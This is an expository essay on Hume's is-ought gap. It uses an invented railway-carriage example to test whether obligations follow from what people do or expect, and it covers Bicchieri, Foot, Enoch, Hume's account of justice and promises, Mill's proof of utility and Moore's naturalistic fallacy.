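# Hume's is-ought gap and whether obligations follow from what people expect or do

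## What it means to derive an "ought" from an "is"

The is-ought problem is whether facts about how things are can establish, on their own, what anyone ought to do. The name comes from a remark by the Scottish philosopher David Hume in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. The is-ought gap, or Hume's law, is the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be done follows logically from descriptive premises alone.

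People often go from an "is" to an "ought" when they reason from facts about other people. For example, someone might argue that a new colleague ought to stay until six because everyone else in the office does, or that taxing sugary drinks would be wrong because shoppers keep buying them. Such arguments raise two questions. Do the things people regularly do, expect, choose or say they want show what they value? If so, does what people value settle what ought to be done?

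### Facts about opinions are still facts

A descriptive statement states how things are, including what people do, expect or believe. A normative statement states what ought to be done, or what is good, right or wrong. The word "wrong" can appear in either kind. "Most people think lying is wrong" is descriptive because it reports what people believe. A pollster could check it, and it would remain true if most people were mistaken about lying. Someone who sees no harm in lying can accept it without contradicting herself. "Lying is wrong" is normative, and a poll does not test it.

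An invented example helps to keep these facts apart. A hundred people regularly travel in the same carriage of a morning train. Of these, 92 keep silent, 88 expect the others to be silent, 61 think people ought to be silent there, and 40 would object to talking. The railway has no rule about talking and has posted no notice requesting quiet. If a newcomer gets on with a friend, ought she to keep quiet?

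All four figures are descriptive. The 92 form a regularity, a pattern in what people do. The 88 have what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), calls an empirical expectation, the belief that a sufficiently large part of a population follows a given rule in a given type of situation. Experience alone can produce such a belief, and a person can hold it without caring whether it comes true. This is easy to miss because the English verb "expect" is also used for demands. A teacher may expect both rain and homework, but she will think somebody has let her down only if the homework is missing.

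The 61 think one ought to be silent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls a personal normative belief. A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think ought to be done, and none of the carriage figures measures it. The two can differ. Bicchieri describes how women who dislike wearing a veil might all keep wearing it because each mistakes the others' compliance for religious conviction and concludes that they expect her to wear one too. People do misjudge one another in this way. She cites a survey from the early 1970s in which all the Oregon landlords questioned said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would.

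Despite its name, a normative expectation is a descriptive fact about somebody's mind. Bicchieri uses such expectations to explain why people conform. On her account, a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it provided they believe that others follow it and expect them to do the same; some people also need the prospect of reward or punishment. Her theory is about what motivates people, and when she introduces it she explicitly sets aside what grounds the obligation they believe in.

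The carriage totals also don't show why passengers keep silent. Since 92 keep silent and only 61 think one ought to, at least 31 are silent for some other reason. They may be asleep, have nobody to talk to, or fear a scolding.

### Three kinds of "ought"

"Ought" has more than one sense. An instrumental "ought" has the form "if you want X, do Y". *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"* (Hauptli, 2013) summarises an example from the British philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a traveller should take the train because she wants to go home. If she turns out not to want this, the speaker has to withdraw the advice or find some other support for it, as Foot explains in *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative*.

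A moral "ought" still applies to someone who has no desire to follow it. For example, someone who is told that he ought not to deprive innocent people of their liberty cannot cancel the judgement by replying that he doesn't care about them.

A practice-relative "ought" states what the rules of a game, custom or institution require, whether or not anyone has reason to follow them. Foot imagines a club secretary telling a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary need not withdraw this on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and would enjoy a reputation as an iconoclast, because the rule still applies to him even if he has no reason to obey it.

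The legal philosopher David Enoch makes the same point in *Reason-Giving and the Law* (2011), using chess, etiquette and duelling. A man can accept that the code of honour gives him an honour-related reason to issue a challenge and still ask whether he really has a reason to do so. Enoch treats legal reasons the same way. He compares "legal" in "legal reason" to "imaginary" in "imaginary friend", since having an imaginary friend does not entail having a friend.

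In the carriage, "whisper if you want to avoid an argument" is instrumental advice, and it is sensible when 40 passengers would object to talking. "One keeps quiet in here" is practice-relative, if the habit has become a custom. "It would be wrong to talk" is a moral claim.

Oughts that are relative to a practice follow easily from facts. Given the rules of chess and the position on the board, a player whose king is in check ought, by the rules, to get it out of check. Such cases don't violate Hume's law, because "by the rules she ought to" only describes what the rules require. The derivation becomes questionable when "by the rules" is dropped from the conclusion.

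Foot doubted that morality gives people reasons to act regardless of their desires any more than etiquette does. She argued that either people can create reasons for acting by making up silly rules and phrasing them with "should", or a "should" that ignores the hearer's desires does not by itself imply a reason. Anyone who takes the second view must then explain why the moral "should" is different, and she thought nobody had. Even someone who rejects her conclusion about morality can find the dilemma awkward for customs. Anyone who claims that the habit of the carriage binds a newcomer must identify something in it that a made-up rule lacks.

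### The missing premise

Take the newcomer's question in its moral sense. The simplest argument for silence runs:

1. Of the 100 regular passengers, 92 keep silent.
2. Therefore the newcomer ought to keep silent.

This is invalid, which means that the premise could be true and the conclusion false. More facts of the same sort do not repair it. Raise the 92 to 100, add the other three figures, and somebody can still accept them all and deny the conclusion without contradiction. The argument lacks a bridge premise, a normative premise which, added to the facts, makes the step valid. For instance:

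1. Of the 100 regular passengers, 92 keep silent.
2. A newcomer ought to do whatever at least nine in ten of the regular passengers do.
3. Therefore the newcomer ought to keep silent.

The logic is now in order. The morality is hopeless, since the same premise would oblige her to dodge the fare in a carriage where 92 of the regulars travel without a ticket. A better argument starts from a different figure. Suppose that the 40 who would object to talk would do so because it disturbs them:

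1. Talk would disturb 40 of the regular passengers.
2. One ought not to disturb dozens of people without a good reason.
3. The newcomer has no good reason to talk.
4. Therefore the newcomer ought not to talk.

Many people would accept this one, though they might disagree about what counts as a good reason, which is itself partly a normative question. It now relies on the smallest of the four figures, which describes a minority, and no longer uses the 92. Two people who agree on every number can still disagree about which one matters, and more counting won't settle that.

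A definition may also fill the gap. Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), gives the example "Fritz is a bachelor; therefore Fritz has no wife". This inference depends on the meaning of "bachelor" and not on form alone, since "Obama is a Democrat; therefore Obama has no trousers" has the same form. Adding the definition as a premise makes the argument logically valid. If "what one ought to do" simply meant "what most people nearby expect", the 88 would settle the newcomer's question in the same way. But then a reformer who complained that most people expect the wrong thing would be contradicting herself, and she plainly isn't. Subtler definitions might do better, though the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that every attempt to define "good" by some other property was a mistake, which he called the "naturalistic fallacy".

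### What a fact can contribute

"She ought to keep quiet because they expect it" is ambiguous, because facts can bear on an obligation in different ways. A fact might entail the obligation, so that nobody could accept the fact and deny the obligation without contradiction. Hume's law rules out only this relation. A fact might also trigger an obligation under a principle that people already accept, or be evidence of an obligation that holds independently of it.

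Triggering is the everyday case. When a grocer raises the price of milk, Enoch observes, she gives her customers a new reason to buy less of it, but only because they already had a reason to save money. A pedestrian who steps onto the road similarly gives a driver a reason to stop. Brian Bix, reviewing the paper for Jotwell in 2012, pointed out that this does not violate the is-ought division, since an "ought" premise was in place before the new fact. In the written-out argument, a triggering fact supplies the line about the 40 passengers and leaves the bridge premise unchanged.

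Requests look like an exception. In *Giving Practical Reasons* Enoch imagines asking someone to read his mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't much interest her. She had no reason to read it, he asks, and suddenly she has one. He calls this robust reason-giving, and he wonders whether it is anything more than triggering. The answer turns on two ways of understanding what was true before he asked:

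- Narrow scope: if he asks her to read the draft, she has a reason to read it.
- Wide scope: she has a reason to (read the draft if he asks her to).

On the wide reading, a standing reason exists before anyone makes a request. The narrow reading does not entail this. Still, something has to explain why asking creates a reason when remarking that the draft is really cool does not, and why a colleague's request may create one when a stranger's does not. A standing reason to do what colleagues ask, within limits, would explain both.

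Enoch considers one alternative, taken from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, that the request might itself constitute the reason, much as some believers hold that being obligated is the same thing as being commanded by God. He finds this utterly implausible for requests between colleagues. He concludes that robust reason-giving is a special kind of triggering, in which the person asking intends the other to recognise that very intention and act on it. He admits that he cannot prove a third explanation is impossible. If he is right, the carriage case is easier than the draft case. Nobody in the carriage has even spoken to the newcomer, and if a direct request needs a standing principle to give someone a reason, the unvoiced expectation of 88 strangers can hardly give one without it.

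Evidence of an obligation, unlike a trigger, doesn't help create it. The 61 who think one ought to be silent know the carriage and may know something the newcomer doesn't, such as that nurses coming off a night shift sleep on this train. Their opinion is then evidence of the obligation. One can tell a trigger from evidence by asking whether the obligation would remain if the fact changed. If talk stopped disturbing the 40, the obligation not to disturb them would lapse. But if the 61 changed their minds while the nurses still needed sleep, the obligation would remain, though the newcomer would have less evidence of it.

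Treating an opinion as evidence also requires the further premise that the people who hold it tend to be right about that sort of thing. Anyone can check whether the passengers are right about the nurses, but to check whether they are right about what one ought to do, we would need an independent way to find out what that is.

### From behaviour to values, and from values to "ought"

The carriage example gives the passengers' opinions, but an observer on a real train would see only the silence and couldn't tell whether 92 people were following a custom or were just tired. Bicchieri notes that behaviour forbidden by a rule mostly doesn't occur, but that its absence might have some other cause. Only an inquiry into people's beliefs and expectations can show whether the rule is the reason.

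The identification step is the inference from what a person does or says to what she values. Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes daily and says she wants to stop. Her purchases suggest that smoking matters more to her than the money and the risk, but her words suggest the opposite. She may say it to please her doctor, or she may mean it and give in to the craving every morning. Foot distinguishes what people want from what they feel inclined to do, and remarks that anyone who wants to be a decent philosopher must overcome a disinclination to get up in the morning. On that reading, the smoker's purchases show her inclination and her words show what she wants. But her purchases and words are consistent with either explanation.

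Suppose we know that a smoker values stopping above smoking. We still have to justify the step from what people value to what ought to be done. Given what she wants, she ought, in the instrumental sense, to stop buying cigarettes. It is much less clear that the shopkeeper ought to refuse to serve her, or that her husband ought to hide the packet. Those conclusions need a bridge premise about when one person may override another's choice for the sake of what that other person values.

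Enoch separates motivating reasons, which bring people to act, from normative reasons, which justify what they do. The craving is a motivating reason for the morning purchase, but we could know all about it without knowing whether the purchase is justified. The same holds for settled values. Even if a study established beyond doubt that a manager values humiliating his staff, nobody would conclude that he ought to do it.

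## Hume's passage and his own account of obligation, 1739–1751

Hume published the first two books of the *Treatise* in 1739 and the third, on morals, in 1740. The remark about "is" and "ought" is the last of the twenty-seven paragraphs in the third book's opening section, *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. Hume spends most of the other twenty-six attacking moral rationalism, the view that people discover right and wrong by reasoning alone. Rationalists such as Samuel Clarke held that rightness consists in conformity to reason. On the strongest version of the view, anyone who reasons well can see what is right, and the same standards bind God.

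### The argument that leads up to the passage

Hume first argues that moral distinctions can't come from reason alone, because opinions about duty move people to act and hold them back, and he thinks he has already shown that reason alone does neither. We learn through reason what exists and what causes what, but we act on this only if we already care about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* finds a gap in this argument. Hume seems to need the premise that a moral judgement can move somebody without any further passion, and he offers no support for it.

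Hume then argues that if reasoning could discover vice, vice would have to be a relation or a matter of fact, because people reason either by comparing ideas or by inferring matters of fact. To test the first option, he describes a sapling that grows from an oak's seed until it overtops and kills the parent tree. The sapling has the same relation to the oak as a child who murders a parent has to that parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume thinks the child's choice to kill doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the choice only causes the relation and does not alter it. A rationalist can reply that the relation she has in mind holds between a will and an act, and that trees have no will. Hume would then ask her to specify the relation and to show why it must influence every rational being.

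Hume's example for the second option is wilful murder. However you examine it, he says, you find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. The vice "entirely escapes you" until you look within yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. He compares vice and virtue to sounds and colours, which the science of his day located in the perceiver's mind.

In the famous paragraph that follows, Hume describes a pattern in every system of morality he has met. The author argues for a while in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". Since this word expresses "some new relation or affirmation", Hume says, the author should explain it and give a reason for what "seems altogether inconceivable", namely how this new relation can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from ...". Hume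 thinks this small precaution would overturn all the common systems of morality and show that the difference between virtue and vice does not rest merely on how objects are related, and that reason does not perceive it.

### What the paragraph claims

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant twentieth-century reading treats this as a statement of Hume's law, a thesis of logic that R. M. Hare and others accepted under that name. The words "deduction" and "entirely different" support this reading. But Hume writes only that the step *seems* inconceivable, and he asks for an explanation of it, which would be odd (unless he was being ironic) if he thought nobody could give one. He also doesn't argue for the thesis. Francis Snare observes that on this reading Hume must simply assume that no factual statement is itself evaluative. Attempts at a formal proof came more than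 two centuries later.

A worse difficulty for reading the passage as a law of logic is that Hume seems to break that law in the paragraph just before. He says there that when you call an action vicious, "you mean nothing" except that you have a feeling of blame from contemplating it. Taken literally, this lets a moral judgement follow from a fact about the speaker's psychology.

Other interpreters think Hume is denying that moral judgements state facts at all. If "murder is vicious" only expresses a feeling, it can't be the conclusion of an argument from facts, and the paragraph draws out a trivial consequence. In support, they can cite Hume's claim that the vice of a murder escapes its observer, and his statement in the next section, *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". But Hume also calls disapproval "a matter of fact", though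 one that we find by feeling. His comparison with colours is another difficulty for this reading, since people have true and false beliefs about colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that for Hume a judgement can be true or false without coming from reason alone, because some beliefs come directly from the senses.

A narrower reading limits the point to demonstrative reasoning, which compares ideas, as in geometry. On this reading, people might still reach moral conclusions by probable reasoning from experience. Hume has just been attacking philosophers who promised to make morals as certain as algebra, and he borrows their vocabulary when he says that "ought" expresses a new relation. The reading identifies his main opponents correctly, but it accounts less well for how far he means his argument to reach, because he also claims to have proved "with equal certainty"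 that vice isn't a matter of fact that the understanding can discover.

The remaining reading is about how people first get the ideas of virtue and vice. Someone who had never felt approval or disapproval could not reach them by reasoning from any number of facts. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (Sayre-McCord 2014) compares this to colour vision. A person with no colour vision might sort red things from green ones by some other difference, but she would not be sorting them by colour. Someone who already has the ideas of virtue and vice, though, can learn that a trait makes observers disapprove and infer that it is a vice.

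This last reading is the most likely to be what Hume meant. It fits the murder example, the closing words of the paragraph, and his later arguments, in which he often infers moral conclusions from the effects of a character trait on the people who observe it. On this reading, Hume claims less in the paragraph than readers usually suppose. The logical thesis may still be true even if he did not hold it.

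### What is usual and what is right

Hume considered the argument from what most people do. In a footnote he discusses a theory on which all wrongdoing is a kind of falsehood. A defender of the theory might say that an ungrateful man implies he never received a favour, because people are generally grateful and we would expect him to be so too. Hume doubts that people are grateful enough to justify the inference. Even if they were, he asks whether an exception to a general rule is "in every case criminal" merely because it is an exception. In the next section he denies that virtue is the same as what is natural, if "natural" means usual, because heroic virtue is as rare as "the most brutal barbarity".

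Yet Hume, in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, says that our sense of duty "always follows the common and natural course of our passions". A man usually loves his children more than his nephews, and his nephews more than his cousins, and people blame anyone who departs very far from this order. Hume is describing whom people blame, not inferring their duties from what is usual, and he does not think that this sense of duty always serves them well. On his account, uncultivated moral opinion approves of favouring family and friends because almost everyone does it. This approval makes quarrels over goods worse, so people had to invent a remedy.

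### Why repay a loan?

His account of this invention begins with a puzzle about motives. Hume thinks that when we praise an action, we treat it as a sign of a good motive. We blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows a lack of affection. So the motive that first makes a kind of action virtuous must be something other than the wish to act virtuously. Otherwise the action would be good because of its motive, and the motive would be good because it aims at a good action. Sayre-McCord compares this to a couple who each want only to satisfy the other's desires. Neither has a motive to do anything in particular until one of them wants something else.

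Hume then supposes that somebody has lent him money and wants it back, and he looks for a motive to repay it other than honesty itself. He rejects self-interest because, left to itself, it is the source of all injustice. He also rejects concern for the public. The loan might be secret, so that repaying it sets no example and the public has no stake in it, yet no moralist would say that the duty had lapsed. Besides, people rarely think about the public interest when they pay their creditors. Kindness to the lender fails too, because the lender may be an enemy, a miser with no use for the money, or a debauchee whom it will harm. Hume concludes that the sense of justice comes from "education, and human conventions".

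### The two rowers

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume explains why people need such conventions. Possessions, unlike peace of mind or bodily strength, can pass undamaged from one person to another. There are not enough of them to satisfy everybody, and most people's generosity does not extend far beyond family and friends. If goods were more plentiful or people were kinder, rules of property would be useless, as they already are for air, which nobody owns, and among close friends, who hold things in common.

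In these circumstances each person can see that it is in her interest to leave others' goods alone, provided that they leave hers. When people express this sense of common interest to one another, and each knows that the others share it, they begin to act on it. Hume calls the result a convention. He insists that it is not a promise, and gives the example of two men who row a boat, each pulling because the other does, "tho' they have never given promises to each other". He adds that languages and the use of gold and silver as money develop in the same way. The philosopher David Lewis later developed a formal theory of this kind of coordination.

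The property rule develops slowly, as people learn what happens when they break it. Experience gives them confidence in "the future regularity" of one another's conduct, and Hume says that their restraint depends on this confidence. In the terms introduced above, the confidence is an empirical expectation, and it has the limited role of making restraint worth each person's while. If one of two rowers stops pulling, the other only turns the boat in circles, so he loses his reason to row. But expecting a companion to row would give no reason to row to somebody who had no interest in getting across.

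The rule is that everyone keeps what he has acquired by luck and work. Hume argues that the words "property", "right" and "obligation" make sense only after people adopt this rule. He adds that he isn't calling it permissible to take other people's property before then, since there was no property to take. Once the rule is adopted, some "oughts" follow easily. For example, given the rule and the history of a field, a neighbour ought, by the rule, to keep off it. This "ought" is relative to the practice, like the "ought" of chess.

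Hume also admits that keeping the rule can do harm. A man who returns a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot" acts justly, but the public loses by it. An honest man may ruin himself by a single act of integrity. The benefit comes from the whole scheme, which works only if its rules are general and people apply them steadily. Hume thinks that without it, society would dissolve and everyone would be far worse off.

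### How words can bind

Secure possession does not give people the benefits of trade over time. In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume imagines two farmers. The first farmer's corn is ripe today and the second's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if the second helped today and the first returned the help tomorrow. But the second doesn't trust the first to be grateful, so he leaves the first to work alone, and the next day the first does the same to him. Both lose their harvests because they lack "mutual confidence and security".

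A promise would save the corn, but it is hard to see how words could oblige anyone. Hume considers which act of mind the words might express. A resolution never obliges. A desire to do the thing isn't necessary, since people can bind themselves while openly reluctant. Nor can it be willing the promised action, because the will acts only on the present and a promise concerns the future. That leaves willing the obligation itself, which Hume thinks is absurd. He holds that we say we are obliged to perform an action when its neglect displeases us in a certain way. We would therefore have to will a new feeling in order to will a new obligation, and we cannot will feelings.

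Hume instead explains promises by a public practice. People invent a form of words to distinguish a self-interested exchange from a favour between friends. Whoever uses the words expresses a resolution and also "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails. This gives him a motive he did not have before he spoke.

Hume thinks his theory explains features of promising that otherwise look contradictory. A man who secretly withholds his intention is still bound by his word, but a man who uses the words as an obvious joke is not. Someone dangerously wounded who promises a surgeon a fee owes it, while someone who promises money to a robber does not, although both act from fear. Hume explains these cases by arguing that people's moral feelings about promises follow public convenience. A theory that placed the obligation in a private act of will could not easily explain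 them. Later philosophers have disputed whether promising needs a social practice.

### Interest first, approval afterwards

Hume calls interest the *natural* obligation to justice, and the sentiment of right and wrong the *moral* obligation. In a small group, interest is enough, because anyone can see that a breach threatens an arrangement he relies on. In a nation, the connection is harder to see, and people are tempted to make exceptions for themselves.

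People notice when others cheat, and injustice displeases them even when it is too distant to affect them. Hume attributes this to sympathy, his term for the mechanism that communicates feelings from one person to another. A person who thinks about a theft comes to share the victims' uneasiness, and so disapproves of the theft. She then extends this disapproval to her own conduct, partly by following the general rule and partly by sympathising with what others feel about her. So self-interest leads people to establish justice, and sympathy with the public interest leads them to approve of it. The same happens with promises. Parents and politicians strengthen the feeling, but Hume denies that they could have created it, because "honourable" and "dishonourable" would have meant nothing to people who did not already have moral feelings.

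### Does Hume break his own rule?

Set out in the manner of the earlier arguments about the railway carriage, the account runs:

1. Goods are scarce and easy to take, and people are generous mainly to family and friends.
2. Everyone does better if people generally leave one another's possessions alone.
3. Seeing this, people do so, each expecting the others to do the same.
4. People who consider a breach without regard to their own interest disapprove of it.
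5. Therefore one ought not to take another person's possessions.

The first four lines are descriptive and the fifth is normative, so Hume appears to have done what he complained about in others.

One defence is that Hume never draws the fifth line, because he is only explaining why people feel bound. He introduces the moral part of his account by asking why we "annex the idea of virtue to justice", and his answer concerns the *sense* of moral good and evil. This defence makes him consistent, but someone could accept his whole explanation and still not know whether she ought to repay a loan. The defence also doesn't fit everything he writes. He says in his own voice that the wounded man "wou'd certainly be bound" to pay the surgeon, and that the man who restores the miser's fortune acts "justly and laudably". "Justly" could mean only that the man follows the rules, but by adding "laudably"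 Hume praises what he does.

The other defence is that obligation is nothing more than approval. Hume's remark about obligation and displeasure in his discussion of promises suggests this. If it is right, the fifth line follows from the fourth once we add the definition, as "has no wife" follows from "is a bachelor". But this leaves open whose approval counts. It can't simply be the neighbours', because then the reformer who disagrees with them would again be contradicting herself.

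Hume's answer is that people judge character from a common point of view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we sympathize more with those who are near us or like us, yet we don't rate a man's character lower because he lives far away. We set aside our own interest and imagine the feelings of the people who deal with him. We also discount luck, so we still count a man's generosity as a virtue if he is in prison and helps nobody. Sayre-McCord says that, by this standard, a trait is a virtue if and only if it would win moral approval from the common point of view. Someone can therefore feel approval of a trait without judging it to be a virtue, and can also be wrong in judging that a trait is a virtue.

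A whole society can be wrong in this way. Hume lists chastity among the virtues that depend on convention, and he applies it mainly to women and girls. Suppose everyone in a town approves of this arrangement. A critic could reply that the townspeople would stop approving if they fully entered into the feelings of the women who live under it. On this account, the town's opinion is at most evidence of what people ought to do, and it is poor evidence if nobody has tried to take the common point of view.

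This second defence fits more of the text. Whether it clears Hume depends on what his paragraph meant. If he meant that no "ought" follows from an "is", even with the help of a definition, he broke his own law. If he was asking writers to explain the step and reminding them that it requires feeling, he complied, because the feeling enters at the fourth line. Hume explains why this viewpoint should have authority by saying that it makes the object appear the same to everyone who considers it, so that their judgements can agree. That is a good reason for people who want to agree, but another "ought" is needed for anyone who doesn't.

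### The sensible knave

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume himself raises the hardest case for his account of obligation, a "sensible knave" who grants that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. The knave follows the rule most of the time but breaks it whenever a fraud would enrich him without seriously damaging the system on which everyone depends.

The natural obligation of interest does not bind the knave. When the *Treatise* claims that everyone gains from justice, it compares a society that has rules of property with the collapse that would follow without them. The knave doesn't face that choice, because a single hidden fraud leaves the rules standing, and he enjoys their protection along with the proceeds. Hume's example of the secret loan had already shown the problem, since he assumed that the duty to repay remained when the public had no stake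 in repayment.

Hume concedes that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be difficult to find one that convinces him. His reply is mostly addressed to people who are already honest, who recoil from treachery and value peace of mind and the ability to look back on their own conduct with satisfaction. In his view, the knave gives these up for trinkets. Hume adds that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation and in secret tend to give in to an especially tempting chance and lose their reputation for good. This warning is sound advice for most actual knaves, but it does not answer one who is never caught. The pleasures of a clear conscience will not attract a man who feels no reluctance to cheat, either.

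Commentators disagree about how much this damages Hume's account. Sayre-McCord reports that David Gauthier thinks the account commits Hume to an error that he probably noticed and tried to hide. Marcia Baron goes further and takes Hume to be passing on a noble lie, that justice is a virtue, which he did not himself believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes more charitable proposals about what moves an honest person. Stephen Darwall suggests a disposition to treat the rules of justice as themselves giving reasons, and Don Garrett suggests a policy of conforming to the whole system. Someone like that doesn't calculate, as the knave does, whether paying each debt will profit her. This is a convincing description of honest people, but it gives the knave no reason to join them, because honesty with exceptions is also a policy, and by his own standards a better one.

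The common point of view supports a different reply to the knave. The standard is what people would feel if they considered the fraud, so it does not matter that nobody sees it. They would disapprove, and so would the knave if he took up that point of view. If obligation consists in this disapproval, he is under an obligation whether he cares or not. But he can accept all this and still ask why he should comply, much as Foot's club member might on the eve of his resignation. He can make the same objection to Hume that Hume made to the rationalists, that it is one thing to know virtue and another "to conform the will to it".

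## Mill, Moore and the naturalistic fallacy, from 1861

In *Utilitarianism*, which appeared in a magazine in 1861 and as a book in 1863, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill made one of the most famous attempts to argue from what people want to what is worth wanting. He was defending the doctrine that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so that we should judge all conduct by how far it promotes happiness. In 1903 G. E. Moore accused him of an elementary blunder, which Moore called the "naturalistic fallacy". Critics still often use the term to dismiss arguments that start from what people want or expect.

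### Mill's proof

Mill admits that he can't prove his doctrine in the ordinary way. We can show that medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, but only to someone who already grants that health is good. So Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, looks for evidence of another sort. The only proof that an object is visible, he says, is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that they hear it. In the same way, the "sole evidence" that anything is desirable is that people desire it. His argument then runs:

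1. Each person desires her own happiness.
2. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all of them taken together.
4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and its parts.
5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

The fourth line is an identification step, since it concerns what people in fact value. Mill thinks we can check it by observing ourselves and others. It looks false, because people also want money and virtue for their own sake. Mill replies that a miser first wants money for what it buys, but later wants it for itself because having it has become part of his happiness. This makes the claim hard to test, since Mill can count any counterexample as part of happiness. But he also makes the more testable claim that people can desire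 a thing only in proportion to how pleasant they find the idea of it. Moore objected that a hungry man usually thinks about eating, not about the pleasure of it.

Critics have often read the third line as claiming that everyone desires the general happiness because each person desires his own. In a letter, Mill said he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum must be a good. This reading avoids the mistake, but it adds a premise about summing goods, and people's desires are no evidence for that premise.

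Geoffrey Sayre-McCord opens his defence of Mill's argument, *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, by asking how many serious mistakes a brilliant philosopher can make in one paragraph. Most of the dispute has been about the second line of the argument.

### Does desire show what is desirable?

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore replies that "visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worthy of desire", as "detestable" means "worthy of detestation". If people see a thing, it must be visible, but if they desire a thing, it follows only that they can desire it, and people can have bad desires. Mill himself calls some objects of desire better and nobler than others.

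Moore takes Mill to be defining "good" as "desired", but Mill doesn't say this, any more than he says that "visible" means "seen". This point is from *Mill's Utilitarianism* (1985), an essay in Mill's *Collected Works* that the Online Library of Liberty publishes under F. E. L. Priestley's name. Mill claims only that desire is evidence that something is desirable, which is consistent with some desires being bad. He also didn't generally confuse what is with what ought to be. His essay "Nature" attacks the idea that nature sets a standard for conduct, and he thought people should eliminate many natural tendencies.

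This clears Mill of the bad definition, but it doesn't explain why a desire should count as evidence. In the carriage example, the opinions of the 61 passengers who favour silence are evidence of an obligation only if such people tend to be right, and Mill needs a similar premise about desires. One reason to doubt that premise is that people who believe something is worth having usually feel some desire for it, whether or not the belief is true, so their desire may show only what they believe.

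The *Collected Works* essay develops a more careful view from Mill's remark that only people who have experienced two pleasures can judge between them. On this view, a desire counts only if it comes from having experienced that kind of thing and having been glad of it for its own sake. The longing for fame of a teenager who has never been famous would not count, nor would a patient's wish for an operation, which rests on a belief about its effects. But a bully's desire to humiliate people would count if he has done it before and enjoyed it. Mill could say that the bully's pleasure is good in itself but outweighed by his victims' pain. Someone who thinks such pleasure has no value at all would need a further argument.

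Moore's alternative to Mill's view is not obviously better. Moore held that we know the basic truths about what is good because they are self-evident, and he thought it obvious that the chief goods are personal love and the appreciation of beauty.

### The open question argument

Moore's case against defining "good" is independent of his reading of Mill. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his book, he leaves the question of how people use the word to dictionaries. He asks instead whether goodness has parts, as a horse has legs and a heart, and he thinks it has none. He compares goodness to yellow. Certain light vibrations reach the eye when we see yellow, but they aren't what we mean by "yellow". Similarly, everything good might also be pleasant without "good" meaning "pleasant". Moore uses "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of identifying goodness with some other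 property that good things have.

The definition that Moore chooses to test is a fairly subtle one, on which the good is whatever we desire to desire. Slightly simplified, his argument runs:

1. Suppose that "A is good" means "A is something we desire to desire".
2. Then someone who grants that we desire to desire A, and asks whether A is good, is asking whether something we desire to desire is something we desire to desire.
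3. Nobody who understood the words would need to ask that.
4. But people can sensibly ask whether A is good. Someone who wishes she wanted a quieter life may still wonder whether a quieter life would be good.
5. So "good" does not mean "something we desire to desire".
6. The same goes for every other definition, so "good" is indefinable.

The sixth line goes further than the others support, because the test takes one definition at a time and the next might pass. But the argument becomes more persuasive as more definitions fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) notes that it works equally well for "right", "duty" and "ought". It also applies to Moore's own claim, in the same book as the argument, that "one ought to do X" means "X will produce the most good possible". He gave up this definition after Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1904 that when we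 say people ought to do what will produce the most good, we don't just mean that what will produce the most good will produce the most good.

### Does "obligatory" mean "generally expected"?

The same test applies to a definition of obligation in terms of what people expect:

1. Suppose that "obligatory" means "generally expected".
2. The newcomer to the railway carriage grants that the passengers generally expect silence.
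3. If she then asks whether silence is obligatory, she is asking whether they generally expect what they generally expect.
4. But she is not asking that. She knows about the 88 and wants to know whether she owes them her silence.
5. So "obligatory" does not mean "generally expected".

The word "expected" might mislead here. If it means "predicted", the definition fails, since the regulars may also predict that somebody will leave a newspaper on the seat, and nobody is obliged to do that. If it means that people think one ought to keep quiet, the definition uses "ought" to explain obligation. And if the "ought" in their thought also means "people think one ought to", the definition never explains what they are thinking.

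Moore also argued that definitions of this sort can't account for some moral disagreements. If one person says that gambling is wrong and a foreigner says that it isn't, they plainly disagree. But if "wrong" meant "most people in my society disapprove", both might be correctly reporting opinion at home, and they would have nothing to disagree about.

None of this affects "oughts" that are relative to a practice. Facts about the carriage may settle whether its custom requires silence, but they don't settle whether the newcomer ought to follow it.

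In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argues against the related idea that whatever is normal is good. Its defenders might cite health, which is the normal state of an organism and obviously good. Moore is willing to believe that health is good, but he denies that its being normal shows this. He offers Shakespeare's excellence as an example of something good that was not normal. He also complains that recent books had called genius abnormal to suggest that nobody ought to encourage it.

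### How Moore's thesis differs from Hume's

Philosophers often use the same name for Hume's law, which is about inference, and Moore's thesis, which is about what goodness is. R. F. Atkinson, in *J. S. Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, describes the naturalistic fallacy as the view that a value judgement follows deductively from a factual statement, which contradicts Hume's law. Kovesi, in *Principia Ethica Re-examined*, argues that philosophers in Hume's tradition were not justified in taking over Moore's book as they did.

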